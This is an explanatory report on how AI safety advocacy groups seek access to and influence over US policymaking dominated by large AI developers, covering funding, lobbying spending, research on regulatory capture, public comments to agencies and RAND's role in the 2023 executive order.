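# How AI safety advocacy groups gain access to policymaking dominated by large AI developers

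## The groups, the channels and how influence is recognised

AI safety advocacy groups are non-profit organisations that press governments for rules to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape their operators' control. A few groups are older, but most of their growth came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the public debate over AI risk the following year.

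The same officials also hear from the large developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies employ far more lobbyists than the advocacy groups do, and they know things about their own systems that outsiders can rarely check. They do not all want the same rules. Anthropic, for example, lobbies on its own behalf and also funds political campaigns in favour of regulation, so the industry and its critics cannot be neatly separated.

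A group has access when policymakers hear it out, for example by meeting with it, reading its letters or returning its calls. Influence means that a rule is different from what it would have been if the group had not acted. A group can have a lot of access and no influence, and groups, companies and officials all have reasons to blur the distinction.

### Who the groups are and who pays them

Expert institutes, such as the Institute for Law & AI, publish analysis and suggest legal wording, and officials may consult them without thinking of them as campaigners. Lobbying organisations such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation follow particular bills and meet the legislators who will vote on them. PauseAI and ControlAI run mass campaigns, asking people to write to their representatives or attend demonstrations. Electoral groups try to change who holds office. In the United States,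 many are super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates.

Many groups do more than one of these jobs. ControlAI briefs members of parliament and organises the public, and the Future of Life Institute lobbies, advertises and makes grants. Under American tax law, a charity that takes tax-deductible gifts may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates, so some groups keep a sister organisation for politics, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund.

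The groups' money comes from a small circle of wealthy donors. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is another large donor, and the Future of Life Institute got much of its wealth from a cryptocurrency gift by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic. These investments prove nothing about the advice their grantees give, but opponents of regulation often bring them up, and the grantees have to answer for them in a way that a group with thousands of small donors would not.

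Civil rights, labour and child-safety organisations also work on AI, but they focus on discrimination in hiring or policing, surveillance at work, and chatbots that harm minors. Many are older than the safety groups, and unions have large voting memberships, which most safety groups lack. These organisations ally with the safety groups against proposals that threaten them all, such as a federal law cancelling state AI laws, but compete with them over which harm to address when a legislator has room for only one AI bill. An AI ethics researcher interviewed for a 2024 study of industry influence complained that police, military and surveillance uses of AI are ignored because attention goes to text and image generators.

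### What each channel requires

A channel is a route by which outsiders try to influence a decision. Advocacy groups and developers mostly use the same channels, but each has its own requirements, and few organisations can meet them all.

| Channel | What it chiefly requires |
|---|---|
| Private meeting | Information the official can use, or an existing relationship |
| Written comment to an agency | Staff time and evidence; open to almost anyone |
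| Sponsoring a bill | A friendly legislator, drafting skill, and people to follow the bill through every stage |
| Letters and calls from constituents | Supporters who live in the right districts |
| Lawsuit | Legal standing (usually, a concrete injury of one's own) and lawyers |
| Election campaign | Money for advertising, or volunteers and votes |
| Press coverage | A newsworthy finding and a spokesperson journalists trust |

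Written comments seem to be the most equal of these channels. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that commenters give regulators. In a lawsuit, standing is the hardest requirement for a safety group to meet, because courts normally require a plaintiff who has already been harmed or is about to be, and the groups are mainly concerned about a disaster that has not happened. So they tend to look for an official, such as a state attorney general, who can act without having been harmed personally.

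Developers have some routes to influence that no non-profit can copy. They can promise investment or threaten to withhold a product. They can also publish their own safety policies and invite lawmakers to use them as a starting point for legislation. A law based on such a policy would require little change from a developer that already follows it.

### Information as the price of access

Legislators vote on far more subjects than they or their staff can master. A lobbyist who brings a clear explanation, a likely objection and a usable paragraph of legal text saves an office days of work. In 2006 Richard Hall, a political scientist, and Alan Deardorff, an economist, built on this a theory that lobbying is mostly a subsidy, which gives legislators who already agree with the lobbyist the means to do more about it. The theory would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies and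 comparatively little with the undecided, as cainhillier describes in *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, a Substack essay on AI lobbying. It would also explain how a lobbyist's sentences end up in bills, since an office that trusts the source does not spend its scarce hours checking them.

The theory is partly encouraging for safety groups, because helping one well-placed ally who needs technical expertise may be worth more than meeting fifty sceptics. But the subsidy depends on having something to give, and developers have a large advantage. They know how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests and which incidents never reached the press, and they choose how much of this to disclose. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek out those with expertise, and the dominant companies that supply it have their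 own interests in the result.

A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that companies like to fight "in the … technical weeds", and compared debating them to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Outsiders are at a disadvantage in such debates even when they are right. Another interviewee pointed out that a narrow technical discussion also drives away groups that have a legitimate stake in the question but no engineers.

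Advocacy groups know less about AI systems than the companies that develop them. They try to close this gap by hiring researchers, passing on the findings of third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test its models) and talking to former employees. Developers still know more about their own systems, but the groups can give officials a second opinion. That may be what officials most want when everyone else they meet is selling the product under discussion.

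Elected officials meet lobbyists partly for information, but also because they feel more or less obliged to, since a refusal looks like a snub. Some also enjoy the company of a famous technology executive.

### Two studies of industry influence

Regulatory capture is the bending of rules or public bodies to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, but scholars disagree about what it includes. One well-known definition, by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, covers any process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", which is broad enough to include an advocacy group with rich donors. Wei and colleagues count a case as capture only if industry influence produced a policy outcome against the public interest. Under their definition, a company that successfully lobbies for a rule that serves the public interest has not captured the regulator. This definition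 is more useful, but it requires anyone alleging capture to first say what the public interest was, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed offered 14 different goals for AI regulation.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees came from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers showed them a table of possible mechanisms of influence, asked what was missing, and then asked which mechanisms mattered most in AI policy.

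Agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and remedies officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Examples include warning that regulation would hand victory to China and offering a company's voluntary policy as the model for a law. Advocacy, meaning direct contact such as private meetings, dinners and panels, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Only four interviews treated donations and gifts as important at the time, though election spending in 2026 has probably made that number out of date.

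Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep competitors out. That is the older meaning of capture and the basis of the accusation, prominent in the 2026 elections, that safety rules serve incumbents. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though people who cite the paper as proof of capture tend to leave this out.

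These numbers count the interviews in which a mechanism came up and don't measure how much any mechanism changed a rule. The sample was not random and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Giving people a list also makes them more likely to name what is on it. The interviews took place before any US state had a law on frontier models, so the experts were judging a debate that had barely begun.

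In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and the revolving door to "ethics washing" and disregard for existing law, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The team found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters stories. The most common justification in the coverage was that regulation stifles innovation.

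Two people read each of the 100 articles independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to reach a shared reading, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team using the same list would arrive at a rather different total.

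The choice of articles matters at least as much. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The forum collection was designed to contain stories about regulation and capture, so the 40% does not represent AI news in general. The 3% may be low because lobbying usually happens where no reporters are present. Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as breaches of copyright or privacy law, are misconduct but not ways of influencing a rule. Birhane and colleagues state that their work is descriptive and cannot connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes, so it is useful mainly as a catalogue of things to look for.

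Neither study examined the same questions for advocacy groups. Together they describe well what industry does, but they do not establish how often it works or whether anyone else's efforts work better.

### What the lobbying figures cover

US federal law requires organisations that lobby above a certain threshold to report their spending every quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia declared $2.15 million for July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter.

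The growth in lobbying spending is at the newer companies. Meta's total hardly changed from the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) recorded a year earlier. Anthropic's biggest quarter of 2025 was only slightly more than $1 million, and OpenAI first passed $1 million in a quarter in 2026, as UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) notes. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists employed by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

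The three records for the third quarter add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog Project On Government Oversight published a total of about $7.5 million for the same companies. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. The tax definition includes some state-level and grassroots lobbying that the statute leaves out, so Nvidia's narrow lead over Anthropic may come only from the difference in definitions.

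These tallies cover companies. Safety groups that lobby Congress file the same forms, but the best available comparison of the two sides counts lobbyists rather than dollars, and it is old. Industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures by Cheng and Tanglis that Wei and colleagues cite. The other 15% worked for everyone else, including universities, unions and civil rights organisations, so the safety groups' share was smaller still. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters in October 2026 that all the money was on the side of no regulation. That overstates a real imbalance, because Anthropic, one of the largest spenders, also finances campaigns for regulation.

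Lobbying disclosure forms leave out most of what one would want to know. They group topics together without showing how much time went to each. *Feeling the Elephant*, by cainhillier, gives the example of Microsoft, which paid a lobbying firm $60,000 in a single quarter for work on AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and other subjects. Companies need not name the legislators or staff their lobbyists met. The word "safety" may refer to protecting children online or to preventing a model from evading control. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the forms list bills without showing whether the company supported or opposed them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimates that Washington lobbyists were paid almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.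 That total is a fair guide to how much lobbying took place, but a poor one to what it achieved.

### Money, veto points and the advantage of the status quo

Political scientists have mostly failed to find a strong link between spending and success. Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). According to cainhillier's summary, they found no meaningful relationship between the money a side spent and its chance of winning.

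This finding is less encouraging for poor organisations than it sounds. Rich interests often oppose each other, so the statistics can show little effect of money even when both sides needed it to take part. Existing law also reflects earlier victories, so a wealthy side may be spending to keep what it already has. The research also predates super PACs. It does show, however, that spending totals alone are not a reliable guide to who wins.

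Whether a side wants change helps predict its success, because a bill's supporters have to get it past every veto point, while opponents need to stop it at only one. A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a measure. For example, a committee chair can refuse to schedule a vote, a second chamber can reject the bill, or a governor can veto it. Suppose a bill has to pass five such stages and has an 80% chance at each, independently of the others. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. A sixth stage would lower that to about 26%.

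In interviews with lobbyists, the political scientist Christine Mahoney found that 81% of American advocates who defended the status quo reported at least some success, against 41% of those who wanted change. Her American sample had only 65 cases, and the lobbyists rated their own success. Success was also rarer on broad, contested and heavily reported issues. AI regulation is all three, so both sides are likely to miss most of their aims.

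When no rule exists, the advantage belongs to those content with having none, and for most of the past few years that has meant developers opposed to regulation. Safety groups gain the advantage when a state law is already in place and companies ask Congress to override it, because the developers must then win at every stage, and safety groups need only one well-placed senator or committee to block them.

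### Three tests of influence

Researchers cannot observe how a legislative session would have gone without an advocacy group, so they commonly use three indirect tests of its influence. They can compare successive drafts of a measure and look for changes that match the group's requests, measure how close the final rule came to the group's stated aims, or ask decision-makers what changed their minds.

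An invented case shows how each way of recognising influence can go wrong. A state bill gives developers 30 days to report a serious AI failure. A safety group writes to the committee and asks for 3 days. The next version of the bill allows 15 days, the governor signs it, and the group announces a victory.

A committee lawyer copied the 15-day deadline from a neighbouring state's law and never opened the group's letter. The texts still support the announcement, because the letter came first and the deadline moved in the direction it asked for. The group had asked for 3 days as an opening bid and would have been glad of 20, so 15 days looks like a rather bad result only when judged against its stated aims. The bill's author thanks the group at the signing ceremony because she wants its supporters' backing at the next election and would rather not mention the company lobbyist who had told her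 privately that 15 days would be fine.

The group did influence the bill, though not the deadline it takes credit for. A month earlier, its director had persuaded the committee chair to refuse a developer's amendment that would have deleted the reporting duty altogether. Nobody filed the amendment, so it doesn't appear in any version of the bill, and the chair does not want to discuss it.

Better evidence can catch some of these mistakes. An unusual phrase that appears in a group's letter and later in a statute is less likely to be a coincidence than a matching round number. Emails released under public-records laws can establish the order of events. Testimony is more credible when it goes against the witness's interests, as when a developer's own lobbyist blames a group for a clause. But lobbyists also have a reason to overstate a group's influence, because clients would rather hear that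 they lost to a strong opponent than that their strategy was poor.

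## Emails to state legislators and written comments to US agencies

Even a very small group can email legislators and submit written comments to federal agencies, because doing so can take no more than the time needed to write them. Researchers can also measure the effects of these channels better than those of most others, because they can randomly assign which offices receive which emails, and because agencies publish most of the comments they receive, along with the draft and final texts of their rules.

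### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories or facts do more to interest legislators in AI. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 in total. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control email only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type of email had two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics and social effects. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

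The researchers randomly chose which email each office received. With thousands of offices, each email went to roughly the same mix of parties, states and levels of interest in AI, so a large difference in response most likely came from the emails themselves. The researchers also registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick the most flattering outcome after seeing the data.

They measured engagement by whether someone clicked through to the material, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, though Schiff and Schiff give 30% for stories in a blog post for the London School of Economics. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others.

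Legislators engaged about equally with stories and facts. This is encouraging for groups that cannot see developers' internal data, since anyone can tell a legislator about a publicly known incident. Legislators also engaged equally with the ethical and economic framings, whatever their party. Neither framing dealt with AI systems that escape control or help build weapons, so the experiment does not show how legislators react to the risks that safety groups care about most. It also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when an email about AI was more of a novelty.

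Offices responded more in the more professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The researchers could not assign states at random, so these patterns may have other causes. If the patterns hold, legislators with the least staff support are also harder to reach by email.

A click does not show that the sender gained a meeting or a vote. An aide may click out of curiosity and never mention the email to the legislator, and an opponent might click to find arguments to rebut. The control email also linked only to an organisation's website, so part of the increase may have occurred because a story or fact sheet is more tempting to open than a home page. The emails offered information and a webinar, and the experiment did not track what legislators later did about any bill.

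### From attention to support

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) came closer to measuring support for legislation. Zelizer worked for a caucus of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in a southern state, and briefed legislators one at a time on bills he chose at random. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 bills. He measured support mainly by cosponsorship, and legislators were 60% more likely to support the bills he had selected for briefings. One bill had a drafting flaw, and the legislators he briefed critically on it became less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it.

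This is much stronger evidence than clicks, but an AI safety group could not easily repeat it. Zelizer came from inside the legislature and offered non-partisan research on behalf of the members' own caucus. Veterans' bills are also unlikely to draw the kind of opposition that AI bills do. His briefings moved legislators who already leaned towards a bill but did not convince the others, which fits the theory that lobbying mostly helps allies do more.

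The equal response to ethical and economic emails also may not carry over to public debate. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024), by one of the two researchers behind the email experiment, compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. Congress tended to follow when the public talked more about AI in general or about its economic side, but not when the public talked more about ethics.

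About 28% of AI messages from members of Congress used an ethical framing, the same share as used an economic one. The public's messages were almost four times as likely to be about economics as ethics, so Congress's interest in ethics seems to have come from somewhere other than Twitter. Advocacy groups are one possible source, but Schiff did not test that, and he warns that his methods can only suggest causes.

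### What commenters cite

Federal agencies write the detailed rules that carry out Congress's laws. An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also publish requests for information to gather views before any rule exists. The public file for either kind of proceeding is called a docket.

Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington collected AI dockets for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Their search of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, returned 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, from 10 agencies, that dealt closely with AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Those dockets had received 13,698 comments.

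The analysis excluded most of these comments. The team removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, of which 8,327 came from individuals and most of the rest were form letters. It then dropped attached reports and news articles, files with little readable text, and near-identical copies from organised campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. In one near-identical pair, an animation artist and a small-business owner complained that AI companies want special exceptions to copyright law.

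The filter makes sense in a study of sources, because one-paragraph comments rarely cite any. But it limits the results to organisations and unusually diligent individuals, so they are weak evidence about most of the people who wrote in.

The team sorted the remaining commenters into individuals, businesses, trade associations and coalitions, civil society organisations, universities, and government bodies. A language model assigned industry codes to organisations, with 84% accuracy on a test set of 100, and the team kept only the codes the model had marked as high confidence. Language models also extracted the citations, which the team sorted into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites using fixed rules, a model and manual checks. Websites made up more than half of the citations.

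A comment of typical length from an individual business cited about four sources. At the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society organisations 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone, by overwhelming an agency with more technical material than anyone else can match. Businesses were not clearly more likely than others to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters in the analysis, 38 accounted for over half of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses.

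But the number of citations is a poor measure of how much an agency learns. A developer describing its own unpublished test results need not cite anything, yet may tell the agency something no university could. Links to a company's technical report and to a blog post can both count as websites. Trade associations also speak for industry, and they cited legal sources at over three times the rate of individual businesses. A company may leave the legal argument to its association and write only a short letter.

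The civil society category does not separate AI safety groups from other organisations, so the safety groups' own record is unknown. One regression table lists 26 dockets, although it covers all 2,664 comments. The other 14 dockets may have contributed no comments after the team's filtering.

### Comments and changes to rules

Supplying evidence probably helps commenters get an agency's attention. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes a survey by Topazian and colleagues in which 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Getting an agency to change a rule is harder, and the commenters who cite the most may not be the ones who succeed.

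In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, according to Fan and Yao's summary in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026). Some earlier research had found little sign of a business advantage. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others again found that agencies respond more to commenters with ample resources, especially businesses.

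If businesses cite less and win more, citations may matter little, or businesses may offer agencies something else. This could be information about what a rule would cost to follow, which a company knows better than anyone, or the threat of a lawsuit. Libgober and Rashin coded comments on major financial rules by hand and found few threats to involve the courts or Congress. That makes information the more likely explanation, although agencies already know that large companies can sue, even if their comments don't mention it. The comparison is also loose, because Yackee and Yackee wrote long before the AI dockets existed.

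An agency's account of the comments it received is also an unreliable guide to their influence. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agency citations to comments came with no change to the binding text in response. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

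US agencies have a legal reason to discuss serious objections at length, even when they plan to reject them. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency disregarded the record, and *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes how courts and agencies used the brief text of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act as the basis for a general duty to answer comments. A safety group named in the explanation of a final rule can be fairly sure that somebody read its comment, but it would need to check the rule itself to see whether the agency acted on it.

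Commenters also cannot take credit for all of the remaining third, since agencies revise their drafts for many reasons. Fan and Yao divided EPA rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched comments to the obligations they addressed. Across 12,243 obligations in 29 rulemakings, the agency revised 69% of those that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. When obligations were compared within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

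Agencies also seem to accept some kinds of requests more often than others. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often. Agencies replied in detail to objections to a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response. A group that needs a success to report to its donors could ask for clearer definitions, but most safety groups want substantive changes that would make developers do things they would not otherwise do.

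Fan and Yao think much of the inequality arises before the agency responds, because some commenters are better able to find the obligations worth contesting. Rossi and Stack (2023) point out that many rulemakings attract no comment from individual citizens or from groups that represent the public. Where such groups do comment, industry submissions often far outnumber theirs. Filing a comment costs little, but using the channel well is expensive. Companies can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on professional comments, according to *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*. A safety group with one good lawyer might do best to look for a rule on which nobody else will speak for the public.

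Much of this research may not apply to AI dockets because it concerns binding rules, and many of the AI proceedings that Tran and colleagues studied have not produced any regulation. A request for information usually has no draft text to amend, and agencies have no duty to answer the replies comparable to their duty to answer comments on proposed rules.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares one such request with consultations in Australia and Colombia. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download. It received 326, including 241 from individuals, 30 from firms and 17 from non-profits. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that officials in all three countries were unresponsive to the comments they received. They based this partly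 on whether the governments gave evidence that the feedback had been useful, so officials who used an idea from a comment without saying so could also appear unresponsive.

Agencies can also skip the comment stage. In *Access Denied*, a Union of Concerned Scientists report, Minovi (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration and found that the agencies had bypassed public comment for 182 of them. Some of those omissions may have been lawful. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, an agency may skip comment for good cause, such as an emergency.

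### Mass-comment campaigns

A group with many supporters and few lawyers may ask thousands of people to send the same letter. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on net neutrality, its rules for how internet providers treat traffic (Corcoran, 2023). Most rules attract far fewer. When an agency does receive this many comments, it still has to process them, which can overwhelm its staff.

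Sending more comments seems to add little influence. Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns during EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2016 for *Lost in the Flood?*. In an early version of the paper, they cautioned that the data could not give definitive evidence of direct influence. Tran and colleagues cite the version published in 2022 for the conclusion that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules, one reason they removed such comments from their own data.

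Identical letters show an agency that many people care about a rule, but they contain no more technical information than a single letter would. The agency has to justify its rule by the statute and the evidence, so it cannot decide by counting supporters. Fan and Yao found that the EPA revised obligations at similar rates whether they had attracted a supporting or an opposing comment, which also suggests that agencies do not treat comments as votes. Elected officials have more reason to care about numbers, so supporters may do more good by writing to their representatives.

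Organised movements can still change what agencies pay attention to. *Making Policy About Distributive Justice* (Judge-Lord, 2022) compared 13,179 pairs of draft and final rules from 40 agencies. When groups raised concerns about who a policy would harm and who it would benefit, agencies more often changed the final rule to address those concerns.

The communities most affected did not necessarily get the policy they wanted. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* found that local environmental justice groups and tribal governments were among the least successful organisations in a hand-coded sample of 182 rulemakings. AI safety groups could face the same problem. An agency might add several paragraphs about catastrophic risk to its explanation of a rule without requiring developers to run any tests.

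### The comments on the AI Action Plan

The largest set of opinions on federal AI policy came from a request for information that the White House issued on 6 February 2025 to help it prepare a national AI Action Plan. The White House had received 10,068 replies by the time it published them in April. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 replies closely and used a language model to classify the full set. They discarded 485 that offered no usable policy advice.

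Technology companies mostly asked for American leadership, national security and light regulation. Hardly any argued for safety measures, though Anthropic did. Civil society commenters put more weight on preventing harm, protecting civil liberties and holding companies accountable. But Carvão and colleagues used "civil society" for almost everyone outside the technology industry, including private individuals, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase, so these views are not those of non-profits alone. The researchers also call the replies a representative snapshot of American opinion, which is too strong a claim because the commenters chose to write in.

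In a trial, two language models agreed on about 99% of classifications by type of institution but only about 85% of classifications by outlook. Finer distinctions, such as that between safety advocates and supporters of "responsible AI", are therefore less certain than the broad contrast between these groups and industry.

Carvão and colleagues published their paper in June 2025, a month before the final plan, so they could not check which requests the White House had accepted. No published study appears to have made that comparison systematically since. A coalition of more than 90 groups declared that Big Tech interests had written the plan, but its statement, on the AI Now Institute's website, appeared a few days before the plan did and cannot have relied on the final text. Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* collects criticism from after the release,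 including a statement by the civil rights organisation Color of Change that the plan would worsen discrimination. These reactions show how unhappy some groups were with the plan, but not whose comments had shaped it.

Even a close match between the plan and a company's letter might not mean that the letter influenced the plan. In the January 2025 executive order that commissioned the plan, the president had already called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so a company that then asked for light regulation was requesting something he had already said he wanted.

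## The US executive branch, from the 2023 order to the 2026 accord

A president can sign an executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies, without publishing a draft or asking for comments. Outsiders who want to change the wording have to reach the few officials writing it, often before the public knows an order is coming. Researchers worried about severe AI risks reached those officials in 2023, but by 2026 the White House was consulting mainly AI companies.

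### Horizon, RAND and Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered severe risks, but also competition, discrimination, lost jobs and the government's own use of AI, according to the summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Safety groups cared most about section 4, which required companies to tell the government when they were training a very large model, how they were protecting it and what their safety tests had found.

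The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (adjustable internal values) by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26, operations. Probably no model on the market in 2023 had used that many, so the rule was aimed at the next generation.

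Few people in government could assess a rule like this, and AI safety funders had been paying to change that. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows such arrangements. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico article from October 2023, reported that current or former fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for several senators working on AI bills. The article appeared before the order and doesn't connect any fellow to the order's drafting.

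There is better evidence about RAND, a research institute that advises the government. Its president, Jason Matheny, worked in the Biden White House until 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity research in May. It gave another $10.5 million in October, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Matheny could decide how to spend all three gifts. He used the October money for a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for policy research.

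In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed several people a proposal to require licences for advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the proposal was not yet final.

The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter about RAND's role in the order, sent to Matheny by Senator Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican. Cruz cited a second Politico article, from December 2023, which reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. He also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. RAND's spokesperson had described the work as initial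 recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) also includes his reply that RAND exists to conduct research and share it. Another RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in writing the order.

RAND's researchers probably influenced the reporting rules. Written drafts are better evidence of influence than a resemblance between testimony and a final text, and RAND disputed only how much it had contributed. However, Cruz wanted to show that RAND had too much power, and his letter does not trace the 10^26 figure to anyone. The order also did not include a licensing system, which had been Alstott's main request in April.

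The White House also heard from others. Former president Barack Obama consulted AI companies, advocacy groups and academics on Biden's behalf, according to Good Morning America. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* reports that Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI strategy, invited the technology critic Tristan Harris and two colleagues to the White House that spring. These conversations might have led to some version of the reporting duty even without RAND.

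### Criticism of the network

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that it was a conflict of interest for congressional fellows to work on rules that could benefit their funders. Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September 2023 Matheny had joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also told Politico she feared that a focus on extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licences would protect the biggest companies from competition.

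Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows' offices or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its findings. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

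Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare their smaller rivals. He seems to be right about a reporting duty with a threshold of 10^26 operations, because a small developer would never reach it. Raji's objection is stronger against licensing, which could stop a growing company just as it was about to catch up.

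The criticism continued after Biden left office. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan into the White House from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan then helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic supported those limits.

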